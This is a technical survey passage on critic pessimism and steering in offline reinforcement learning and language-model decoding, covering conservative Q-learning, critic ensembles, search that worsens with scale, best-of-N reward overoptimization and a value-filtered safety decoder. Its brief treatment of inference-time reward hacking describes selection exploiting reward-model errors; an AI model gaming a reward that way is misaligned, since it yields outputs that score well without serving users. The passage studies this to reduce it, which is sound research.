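Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, rewriting eight methods in one codebase. The table shows average scores per dataset for three of them. Soft actor-critic is an iterative method with no protection against unfamiliar actions. The last row is on a different scale, and its data are drawn from an agent's whole training history, from its first attempts to its best.

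| Data | One step | Implicit Q-learning | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 75.1 | 76.7 | 10.1 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen (3) | 60.6 | 51.1 | 0.5 |
| AntMaze (6) | 19.2 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Training histories (6) | 340 | 513 | 515 |

Soft actor-critic, otherwise useless, did slightly better than implicit Q-learning when the data recorded a whole training history. Such data include many different actions, good and bad, taken in similar situations, so the critic has evidence about the actions an improving policy tries. One-step improvement gained less from that variety and did no better than imitating the best tenth of the recorded attempts.

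But many steps don't always work better than one on training histories. On the Atari datasets, which come from the same collection, RL Unplugged, one step did as well as double Q-learning. On AntMaze, the five other multi-step methods that Kang and colleagues ran all scored below the one-step method. One was a tuned version of conservative Q-learning, whose much higher published scores they could not reproduce. Taking many steps helped in the mazes only when the critic learned from recorded actions alone.

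Even implicit Q-learning needed different settings for different data. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 in the mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. Kang and colleagues found that setting τ too high lowered the method's locomotion score by 16%, so moving closer to the best recorded action hurts performance when the data already contain good paths.

One-step methods also need data with some variety in the actions, because a critic can't learn which action is better in a situation where the data contain only one. Gulcehre and colleagues found that plain imitation beat every offline method they tried, including their own, on data from a single expert in a simulated 3D game. When a quarter of the recorded actions were random, imitation did much worse and their one-step method beat it.

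The evidence favors one step when the behavior policy is already fairly good and sometimes completes the whole task, and the data include some alternatives but not enough to evaluate a very different policy. It favors many steps when complete solutions are rare or absent but the data cover the parts the learner could combine into one.

A language model's rollouts on problems it sometimes solves resemble the first kind of data. On problems it almost never solves, they are more like the AntMaze data, but stitching is harder in text because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. A critic can therefore join parts of different texts only if its network treats equivalent positions in them alike.

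## Making the critic pessimistic

An offline learner can't check whether an unfamiliar action is as good as the critic predicts. A pessimistic critic scores actions poorly supported by the training data below its best estimate, so the policy is less likely to choose them. This should limit the harm from coverage error and selection error. Developers can build pessimism into the critic's training loss, or train several critics and use the lowest score.

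### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual loss. Their critic minimizes

α · ( E_μ[ Q̂(s, a) ] − E_data[ Q̂(s, a) ] ) + ½ · E_data[ ( Q̂(s, a) − y )² ]

All states come from the dataset. E_data averages over the recorded actions, and E_μ averages over a distribution μ that gives more weight to actions with high scores. In the simplest case, μ is the new policy. The target y is the reward plus the discounted score of the new policy's next action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The loss pushes down the scores of actions that μ makes likely and pushes up those of recorded actions. If an action is equally common under μ and in the dataset, the two pushes cancel.

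If the critic can store a separate score for every action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q̂(s, a) = y − α · ( μ(a | s) / π0(a | s) − 1 )

where π0 is the behavior policy. Suppose π0 takes each of two actions half the time, the new policy takes the first one 90% of the time, and α is 0.1. The first action's score falls by 0.08 and the second's rises by 0.08. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the score falls by 0.064. This reduction is α times the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies, a measure of distance that *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses to decide how much pessimism a state needs. It is zero if the new policy copies the old one. The lowered scores also enter the targets for earlier decisions, so the critic becomes warier of actions that lead to unfamiliar choices later.

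The penalty depends on how rare an action is, not on how uncertain its value is. If the behavior policy takes an excellent action 10% of the time and the new policy always takes it, the action's score falls by 9α, whether the data contain ten examples of it or 100,000. With more data a developer can safely lower α, but the same α applies to every state. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated robots as random actions made up more of the data. Having fewer expert examples may explain some of that decline.

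### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's average score for the new policy is very likely no higher than the policy's true value. The bound applies only to this average because the loss raises the scores of recorded actions that the new policy seldom takes. Without this upward push, the bound holds for every action, but the estimates are much lower. On one dataset for the simulated hopper robot, that version underestimated the return by 157, compared with 7 for the standard version.

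The proof requires the behavior policy to have some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. It covers critics that store scores in a table and, under further assumptions, linear models and a simplified model of very wide neural networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work. Their practical algorithm updates the critic and the policy together, and its guarantee also requires the policy to change slowly.

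The bound applies only to states in the dataset, which is its most serious restriction for text, because almost every long prefix that a steered model writes is new. Kumar and colleagues also limit how much worse the new policy can perform than the behavior policy, but this guarantee weakens when the data contain few visits to each state, as text data do.

In control tasks, the method did best on data that mixed good and bad behavior. When random and expert attempts were combined, it scored 110.5 on the hopper, while the best earlier method scored 11.1. When the data came from a single policy, it was about as good as the best earlier methods or slightly better.

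### The lowest score of several critics

The alternative is to train N critics from different random starting weights and use the lowest of their scores. For example, three critics might score a familiar action 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, and an unfamiliar one 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95. The unfamiliar action has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60, but the lower minimum, 0.35 against 0.58, so using the minimum favors the action the critics agree about.

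*UNIQ* (2026) explains that if the scores of N critics follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest score is on average c(N) · σ below the mean. Here c(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the same quantity used to measure selection error, and is about 1.54 for ten critics.

This works very well when the critics' errors are independent. In the earlier example with one familiar candidate and sixteen slightly worse unfamiliar ones, a single critic picked an unfamiliar candidate more than 99% of the time. Using the minimum of ten independent critics would do so about once in 8,000 times. But critics that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, using the minimum of ten picks an unfamiliar candidate about 80% of the time. The critics then give similar scores that are too high, so taking the minimum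 lowers the score too little.

Kumar and colleagues tested the minimum on three hopper datasets. The table shows the predicted return minus the actual return.

| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Even twenty critics overestimated enormously. Repeated re-evaluation can inflate all the critics together, and their disagreement then reveals only part of the error.

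*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that the minimum alone, taken over a much larger ensemble, matched or beat earlier methods on similar tasks, but the hopper required 200 to 500 networks. Going from 20 critics to 500 raises c(N) only from about 1.9 to 3.0, so adding pessimism this way takes a lot of compute. A second version of the method, which trains the critics to disagree about how the value changes with the action, needed fewer than 50. With data from an agent's training history, which contain more varied actions, five or fewer were enough even without this addition. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need for large ensembles as a weakness of the plain minimum.

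An ensemble can even make the estimates too optimistic. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studied the common practice of training all the critics toward one shared pessimistic target, in this case their average score minus one standard deviation, which is similar to their minimum. With a shared target, the algorithm computes the standard deviation first and then carries it back to earlier decisions through the critics' generalization between states. This can multiply the standard deviation by negative numbers, which turns the penalty into a bonus. If each critic has its own target instead, it carries back its own error, and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only from the final estimate, which it can only lower.

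This happened in 221 of 1,000 small simulations with linear critics, so it isn't rare, although the researchers designed the simulations to look for it. Training each critic toward its own target removed the problem. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that separately trained networks did especially well in the AntMaze tasks, where substitutes that use less compute by sharing parts of a network failed.

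### When a pessimistic critic amounts to one-step improvement

Conservative Q-learning re-evaluates the policy many times, and one-step improvement never does, yet the two sometimes give similar results. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that they can produce exactly the same policy. Their pessimistic critic uses a classification loss instead of squared error, and a penalty on log(Q̂ + 1) instead of Q̂. When the penalty has a coefficient of exactly 1, the critic converges to

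Q̂(s, a) = Q0(s, a) · π0(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π is the new policy and Q0 is the behavior policy's value. Every round of training evaluates π, but the penalty cancels the effect, and the old policy's values come out multiplied by a ratio of probabilities.

The new policy maximizes the average logarithm of this score, which is log Q0 + log π0 − log π. The last two terms average to minus the KL divergence from the behavior policy. The pessimistic critic therefore has the same effect as a one-step method with a KL penalty. The best policy for this objective is

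π(a | s) ∝ π0(a | s) · Q0(s, a)

For a pass-or-fail reward, this is the rule that Yang and Klein used in FUDGE. A developer who already has a critic of the base model can apply the rule without any pessimistic training. In the example with options A and B, the resulting policy chooses B 40% of the time and always succeeds afterwards, for an expected reward of 0.76, about halfway between the base model's and the best possible. The repeated evaluations do not correct B's score, because the penalty exactly cancels what they would add.

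The proof assumes a separate score for every state and action, positive rewards, exact training targets and a critic that has converged. The new policy may only take actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes. Eysenbach and colleagues also list deterministic dynamics as an assumption, which text generation satisfies. The result for a coefficient of 1 doesn't carry over to other values, although a version with an extra penalty covers weaker pessimism.

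The two policies were nearly identical in small grid worlds that met the assumptions. Standard conservative Q-learning breaks several of those assumptions, but it still resembled one-step improvement at a moderate penalty of 10. In one grid, both methods moved away from the best reward in the same places. With a small penalty, conservative Q-learning behaved like ordinary Q-learning, and with a very large one it should copy the behavior policy.

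On four D4RL datasets, the one-step critic always underestimated the new policy's return, as expected from continuation error. Conservative Q-learning overestimated the return on two of the four, despite its lower-bound guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the penalties that give good returns in practice may be too weak for the guarantee to hold.

### Search that lowered a controller's score

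In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied a critic that steers a search. They began with MR.Q, a controller for simulated robots that learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. MR.Q uses the world model only to learn useful features and chooses actions with an ordinary policy network. Chang and colleagues added a search that tries 512 three-step action sequences in the world model. The search scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the critic's estimate of the rewards after the third step, and it favors the sequences with the highest scores. The robot performs the first action, and the search starts again.

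On five tasks from the Gym collection, search cut the average score from 1.46 to 0.67, where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches TD3, an older standard method. The score on the walker fell from 6,039 points to 169. The world model was not obviously the cause, because its predictions were more accurate on most tasks than those of TD-MPC2, a planner designed around the same kind of search. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 tasks from another collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, but made it worse on four of the five Gym tasks.

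Chang and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the data and the critic's target. The actions in the data come from the search, but the critic learns the value of the policy network without search, because running a search for every training target would take far too much compute. The critic therefore has to score the network's actions in situations where the data contain the search's actions. In guided decoding the mismatch is reversed, since the data come from the unsteered model and the critic then has to score steered text.

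In nearly every environment, adding search made the critic overestimate the return the robot actually achieved while searching. Of the tasks in this comparison, only the one with the four-legged Ant robot improved with search, and it had the smallest overestimation. To reduce the overestimation, the researchers built MRS.Q, which trains ten critics and uses the lowest of their estimates both in the training targets and at the end of each searched sequence.

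| Benchmark | No search | Search added | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On Gym, pessimism mostly reversed the drop in performance that search had caused. The 95% intervals for MRS.Q (1.46 to 1.60) and for the controller without search (1.41 to 1.52) overlap. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid performs tasks such as climbing stairs, search with pessimism clearly beat the original controller. Part of that comparison is uneven, because MRS.Q chose a new action every step, while the other two versions chose one every second step.

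MRS.Q also removes the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions and changes some details of the world model. Reducing the ensemble from ten critics to two, which makes the critic less pessimistic, lowered the Gym score by 0.63 but the Control Suite score by only 0.04, so most of the recovery on the Control Suite must have come from the other changes. Five critics did as well there as ten, and search still didn't improve on the original controller. BMPC, which trains the policy network to imitate the search, scored higher at 0.86. Chang and colleagues suspect that overestimation matters less on these tasks because rewards are frequent and no attempt ends early. Increasing the ensemble to twenty critics changed no benchmark by more than 0.05.

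Another test is closer to guided decoding because it kept the pessimistic training but changed how the search scores its candidates. Using the average instead of the minimum during the search lowered the Gym score by 0.33 according to the paper's summary, or by 0.72 based on its single-task results. Either way, pessimism when choosing among candidates mattered on Gym, though the loss on the Control Suite was only 0.02.

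These results also qualify the warning from Ghasemipour and colleagues, since MRS.Q trains its critics toward a shared target and still overestimates less. Unlike an offline learner, it keeps collecting data, which can correct some of its mistakes. The extra critics also add a manageable amount of training time. Without search, they raised the total from 10 hours to 16, while the full method with search took 53.

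### Re-ranking the actions of other robot policies

In robotics, a conservative critic has steered policies that produced none of its training data. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic on about 175,000 recorded robot demonstrations, counting the last three steps of each as a success. They then used it with five existing policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In their method, V-GPS, the policy proposes up to 50 actions at each step, and the critic ranks them.

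They chose a variant of conservative Q-learning called Cal-QL, which stops pushing a score down once it is below the value of a reference policy. Because they didn't plan to re-evaluate the steered policy, they wanted values close to those of the best policy the data could support. Aiming for those values addresses continuation error, and the conservative penalty addresses coverage error.

On a real robot arm, V-GPS raised one policy's average success rate from 24% to 44%, with 20 attempts at each of six tasks. The largest gain was in placing a mushroom on a cloth, where the success rate rose from 35% to 70% because the robot stopped dropping the mushroom too early. In simulation, each of the five policies improved on average, but some only slightly. For example, the largest policy, OpenVLA, went from 24% to 27%. The simulation results are the best of several settings for each policy, so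 those gains are probably somewhat too high.

Nakamoto and colleagues also varied the number of candidates and compared Cal-QL with a critic from implicit Q-learning, which doesn't explicitly penalize unfamiliar actions. The table gives success rates for putting an eggplant in a basket in simulation. The unsteered policy succeeded 49% of the time.

| Candidates per step | Implicit Q-learning | Cal-QL |
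|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

The implicit Q-learning critic made the policy worse at 30 candidates and above, as expected if a larger selection contains more overrated actions. Cal-QL worked with more candidates, but it also did worse at 100. On a second task, picking up a can, neither critic showed a clear trend. The critics also differ in ways other than pessimism, such as how long they were trained. Steering OpenVLA with the implicit Q-learning critic gave an average success rate of 31%, higher than with Cal-QL.

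The critic needed good candidate actions. When it ranked random ones, the robot never succeeded at the eggplant task. The two algorithms also trained policies alongside their critics, but these failed every time on the two tasks reported, mainly because they never learned to close the gripper. The five policies had learned from collections that include the critic's demonstrations, so the mismatch was milder than their different origins suggest. Nakamoto and colleagues expect the critic to help little with completely unfamiliar objects or instructions.

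### Pessimism in guided decoding

There is little direct evidence on conservative critics for unfinished text. Bhandari and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem, which assumes an exact critic, to justify the guided searches that their work builds on. Researchers have applied pessimism to choosing among complete responses, but a critic that judges only those doesn't have to predict how the model will continue.

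The closest work on partial solutions is *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). Yu, Li and Wang found that value-guided search loses its advantage over unguided sampling as the number of samples grows, and eventually does worse. They attribute this to the value model giving unreliable scores to reasoning paths it has not seen. Their value model estimates the uncertainty of its scores, and the search uses a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each candidate from the model's range of plausible scores. The search therefore sometimes selects an uncertain candidate that a pessimistic rule would usually reject.

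On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues' search found at least one correct solution among 16 samples for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary value-guided search. This measure rewards variety, because wrong solutions don't count against the search as long as one is right. The result shows that uncertainty estimates can help a search over text, but not that lowering uncertain scores would. If the system has to return a single answer, trying uncertain candidates is riskier, and pessimism might do better.

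Pessimism may also discard rare but correct solutions. At η = 0.1, soft steering multiplies the weight of a prefix with a 1% chance of success by 221, but only by 23 if it uses the lowest estimate from several critics and that estimate is 0.1%. Using the lowest estimate would also protect against a prefix that has no chance of success but that one critic overrated. The critics' disagreement alone can't distinguish these two cases, but further rollouts from the prefix can.

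Even well-calibrated pessimism doesn't correct continuation error, because the base values are usually too low already and pessimism lowers them further. In the A/B example, every critic would score A correctly. B's base value is 0.4, and an estimate of it from 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.05. The lowest of ten such estimates, each from its own rollouts, would average about 0.32. B's true value under strong steering is 1.0, so pessimism moves the score further from it. More base-model rollouts would raise the score again, but only to 0.4.

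## Limiting how far the critic can move the model

A developer can also limit how much the critic's scores change the output, without changing the scores. Weaker steering reduces all three errors. In the A/B example, the continuation error for option B falls from 0.6 under strong steering to 0.24 at λ = 1. Coverage error falls because the model stays closer to familiar text, and selection error falls when there are fewer candidates. But the limit also reduces the effect of correct scores.

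The usual limits are the strength λ (or the temperature η) in tokenwise steering, and the number of candidates K and the block length M in blockwise selection. Some newer methods steer only when a score is low.

### What each setting limits

In tokenwise steering, if the candidates' scores for a token span a range R, the KL divergence for that token is at most λ²R²/8. This is because the divergence grows with λ at a rate of λ times the variance of the scores, which can't exceed R²/4. If all candidates have the same score, steering changes nothing. In the two-token example from the first section, R is 0.5 and λ is 2, so the limit is 0.125, just above the actual divergence of 0.12.

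Blockwise selection uses only the ranking. Suppose that no two blocks have the same score, and let u be the share of the base model's blocks that score below a given block. Best-of-K makes that block K·u^(K−1) times as probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning blocks. Since log u averages −1/K for the winner, the divergence per block is

log K − (K − 1)/K

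Mudgal and colleagues multiply this by the number of blocks to get an upper bound for the whole response. The true divergence is lower if some candidates are identical, which is common for very short blocks. The last column of the table gives the number of complete responses that ordinary best-of-K would have to choose from to reach the same bound.

| Candidates per block (K) | Bound for one block | Bound for four blocks | Equivalent number of complete responses |
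|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 4,200 |

Choosing among 16 candidates for each of four blocks requires generating about as much text as 16 complete responses, but it can move the model as far as picking the best of 4,200 complete responses. This helps explain how Mudgal and colleagues matched the best of 50 complete responses with only 6 candidates per block. Keeping the total divergence below 10, as in their comparisons, allows 15 blocks with 4 candidates each, but only five with 16.

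Doubling the block length halves the bound, but the user waits longer for each block. Mudgal and colleagues point out that best-of-K can't show the first sentence of an essay until all K essays are complete, whereas blockwise selection can show each block as soon as it is chosen.

The two steering rules are also sensitive to different mistakes by the critic. Suppose a worthless candidate has a base probability of 1%, and the critic scores it 1 and everything else 0. Tokenwise steering at λ = 10 picks it 99.6% of the time. Best-of-4 picks it at most 3.9% of the time, because it usually isn't among the four candidates. When scores differ only by tiny, meaningless amounts, tokenwise steering hardly changes the probabilities, but best-of-K still picks the top-ranked block. Under best-of-K, a critic that assigned every block a fixed random score would therefore use as much divergence as a perfect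 one, with no benefit, so limiting divergence doesn't ensure that steering improves the output.

### When a larger search does worse

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how search performance changes as the search grows. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B and tested them on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems. Their beam search started each round with b partial solutions, generated eight possible next steps for each, and kept the b highest-scoring candidates, repeating until it had b complete solutions. They compared this with b independent attempts by the same model, and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct.

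The experiments used two kinds of critic. The outcome critic estimated the chance of a correct final answer and was trained on 50 or 100 unsteered solutions per training problem. The step critic judged whether each step was correct and was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset.

With a single solution on GSM8K, search using the step critic beat an independent attempt by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On MATH, independent attempts overtook search using the outcome critic at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the search's lead over independent attempts on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the training data contained no problems of that difficulty.

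| Problems | Outcome critic, 1 solution | Outcome critic, 32 solutions | Step critic, 1 solution | Step critic, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

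The losses at 32 solutions were generally larger on harder problems. Unfamiliarity added 6 to 9 points to the outcome critic's losses, but only 1 to 2 points to the step critic's. The model that wrote the solutions had not trained on the missing level either, so the critic was not the only part of the system working on unfamiliar problems.

The measure favors independent attempts because they give 32 separate chances to be right. Solutions from a beam search often share their early steps, so they tend to be right or wrong together. But search also has an advantage in this comparison, because it generates about eight times as much text for the same number of complete solutions.

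A second experiment avoids both problems. Yu and colleagues kept the number of partial solutions at eight and generated more candidates for each. Performance didn't improve and sometimes fell, even though the larger pool contained usable steps for more problems.

In 77 to 89% of the outcome critic's failed searches, the model had produced at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the search discarded all such candidates at some step. These figures probably overstate how often the critic caused the failure. On MATH, a partial solution counted as usable if even one of 16 attempts to complete it succeeded, and a good critic may reasonably reject a candidate with such a low chance of success.

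Yu and colleagues weakened the critic's influence by drawing eight of 64 candidates at random, with probabilities that rose with the scores, instead of always keeping the top eight. At the best settings, this raised the rate at which at least one usable candidate survived by 2 points on GSM8K, 6 on MATH and 11 to 12 on the unfamiliar levels. At the highest temperature they tried, 10, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0. Nearly random selection therefore preserved usable candidates better than the critic's ranking did, probably because the highest-scoring candidates were often variations on the same mistake. They tested this only on individual selection steps and did not measure whether it improved the final results.

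Both models are small and old by current standards. Search with a trained critic helped somewhat newer models in experiments by Dalal and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. But both studies judged a single final answer per problem, so their results aren't evidence for or against the losses that Yu and colleagues found with 32 solutions.

### Why best-of-N eventually degrades

Best-of-K with complete responses is usually called best-of-N, and Dalal and colleagues describe it as a beam search with only one step. It is easier to analyze because the reward model scores finished text, so there is no continuation error. Any harm from a larger N must come from the reward model's mistakes and from selection.

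Suppose the base model answers correctly half the time, and the reward model ranks correct answers above all wrong ones except for one response in 1,000, which is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer. Best-of-N picks a correct answer 99% of the time with 10 candidates, 90% with 100, and only 37% with 1,000, because a set that large usually contains an overrated response. The large errors here are concentrated in rare responses, unlike the equal noise in the earlier Gaussian example.

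Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general theory. They measure the reward model by ε², its mean squared error on the base model's responses. The other quantity they need is coverage, which here describes how well the base model's responses cover those of a better policy π⋆ that serves as the target:

C = E[ π⋆(y) / π0(y) ]

where π⋆ writes y. A large C means poor coverage. If π⋆ writes only the base model's correct answers, in their original proportions, and the base model is right one time in ten, then C is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that once C is at least 16, no selection method can guarantee a loss below ¼√C · ε relative to π⋆. More computation doesn't help, because the limit comes from the reward model's errors.

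For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a response as good as the target policy's. The second term rises with N. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as probable as before, so the mean squared error on the responses it picks is at most Nε², and the average error is at most √N · ε. At ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.1 for N = 4 and 0.5 for N = 100.

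The best N balances the two terms and gives a loss of roughly (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.10, compared with 0.03 for √C · ε, the lowest loss any method could guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases no choice of N brings the loss below roughly (Cε²)^(1/3), because N alone controls both the size of the search and how strongly the reward model influences the result.

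### Selection that tolerates more samples

Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, uses separate settings for the two. It aims to sample each response with probability

π(y) = π0(y) · max( 0, (r̂(y) − m) / β )

where r̂ is the reward model's score, β sets the caution, and m is the cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses scoring below m are never returned. Above m, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, so a very high score gains much less than it would under an exponential rule.

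In practice, the program draws N responses and uses their scores to calculate m. It then goes through the responses in random order and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. Drawing more responses brings the result closer to the intended distribution but doesn't make the rule greedier.

This rule maximizes the expected score minus β times a χ² divergence, the same kind of divergence that measured the average penalty in conservative Q-learning. It counts as pessimistic because the scores' average error under the new policy is at most ε√(1 + 2χ²), so penalizing the divergence penalizes how wrong the scores could be. Like conservative Q-learning, it penalizes departures from the base model even where the scores are reliable.

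In the earlier example, suppose correct answers score 0.9, ordinary wrong answers score 0, and the rare overrated wrong answers score 1. At β = 0.1, the rule returns a correct answer 99.7% of the time, however many responses the program draws. At β = 0.001, this falls to 90%, and at β = 0.0001 the rule returns only overrated answers. The protection therefore depends on choosing β well.

Huang and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the loss is at most a constant times

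√C · ε + βC + ε²/β

Setting β to ε/√C makes this proportional to √C · ε, which matches, up to a constant, the lower limit for any method. If performance starts above the bound, it can still fall as N grows, but not below the bound. According to the same paper, the exponential rule with a KL penalty can miss this guarantee at every temperature. A developer usually knows neither C nor ε, and so must choose β using tests where the true rewards are known.

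Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic rule on math and science questions, using 8,192 responses per question from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. Even with this many responses, best-of-N made results worse in only two of twelve combinations of reward model and test. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. It also used the best β for each case, while best-of-N used a fixed N that was probably too large.

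The researchers suspect that right-or-wrong questions hide the method's advantage. If the target policy writes only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, no response is more than C times as probable as under the base model. Their theory then predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal, so tuning N may be enough for such tasks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a tuning procedure, HedgeTune, that looks for the setting just before further optimization starts to reduce the true reward.

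*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also makes best-of-N pessimistic. It adapts random network distillation, which detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how badly one network predicts the output of a second, fixed network. This method could in principle distinguish a rare but reliable score from an unreliable one. The paper proves an improvement over best-of-N, but only in a simplified setting that it describes as unrealistic for language models.

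### Steering only when a score is low

The methods so far steer every response, including those that would have been fine anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, leave the base model alone unless its next token looks dangerous. Their critic estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues. The steered policy is

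πg(z | s) ∝ π0(z | s) if V(s, z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The program draws a token from the base model and keeps it if its value reaches the threshold c. If not, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. Among all policies that avoid tokens below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The divergence at a position is 0.11 if the excluded tokens have a total probability of 10%, and zero if no tokens are excluded.

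With an exact critic, filtering never lowers the expected safety, which is consistent with the policy improvement theorem. It can also avoid some of the harm from continuation error. In the A/B example, any threshold above 0 and up to 0.4 keeps both first options and then removes b2, which gives an expected reward of 0.8. Tokenwise steering with the same scores reaches at most about 0.72. But if the threshold is above 0.4, the filter removes B and the expected reward drops to 0.6.

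Einbinder and colleagues also bound how often the filter interferes with a response that would have ended safely. The bound follows from the meaning of V. Suppose that the base model's responses to a prompt are safe with probability p, and that D is the probability that V falls below c at some point. At the moment it does, the response still has a chance of less than c of ending safely. So at least (1 − c)D of all responses both fall below c and end unsafely, which means that D is at most (1 − p)/(1 − c). Fewer than cD fall below c and end safely. As a share of all safe responses, needless interventions are therefore at most

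c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

At p = 0.9, this is 2.8% for c = 0.2, 11% for c = 0.5 and 44% for c = 0.8. The same formula holds over many prompts if p is the overall share of safe responses.

A learned critic needs a different guarantee. Einbinder and colleagues take a set of safe base-model responses and record the critic's lowest score in each. They set the threshold c so that only a chosen share α of these lowest scores fall below it. On average, the filter then interferes with at most a share α of new safe responses, provided that they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. This holds however inaccurate the critic is, but a poor critic leads to a low threshold that catches few unsafe responses.

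The mismatch between base and steered text does not weaken this guarantee, because until the first intervention the response is base-model text, which is what the critic learned from. After that, the critic scores steered text, and the new continuation is not guaranteed to be safe.

### How much safety the filter buys

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three small open models and three collections of prompts, many of them requests for harmful content. A Llama model labeled responses as safe or unsafe to train the critic and to evaluate the results. It agreed with the researchers on 91% of 280 examples. The table gives percentages for two of the collections, and the safety figures have a standard error of about 2 points.

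| Allowed needless interventions (α) | Safe, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Safe, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| 5% | 83 | 83 | 87 | 85 |
| 25% | 90 | 64 | 86 | 69 |
| 45% | 94 | 44 | 90 | 48 |
| 65% | 96 | 31 | 93 | 31 |
| 85% | 96 | 13 | 95 | 15 |

At α = 5%, the filter did not measurably improve safety, even though it changed 17% of the responses on HH-RLHF. Responses that were already safe account for at most 4 of those 17 points, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe responses without making them safe. This happened because the threshold was low and a replacement token has to score only slightly above it. Larger gains required changing many safe responses. At α = 45%, the share of safe responses rose by about 10 points, but the filter changed up to 38 safe responses in every 100.

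The filtered responses were much more similar to the base model's than those from three other steering methods. This is probably partly because the filter keeps the base model's token whenever that token passes, while the other methods always draw a new one and would produce different text even with very weak steering. Helpfulness is a more informative comparison, and at the same level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the others and sometimes more so.

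Einbinder and colleagues also argue that filtering is more robust than tokenwise steering to errors in the critic. If no score is wrong by more than ε, errors can shift at most tanh(λε/2) of the probability at a given position under tokenwise steering. With ε = 0.1, this is 10% at λ = 2 and 46% at λ = 10. Errors affect the filter only when they move a token across the threshold c, so filtering is more robust when few tokens have values near c. In text, many tokens often have values near c, because a single token usually changes the chance of a safe ending very little. When a response approaches the threshold, nearly all the candidate tokens are therefore close to it.

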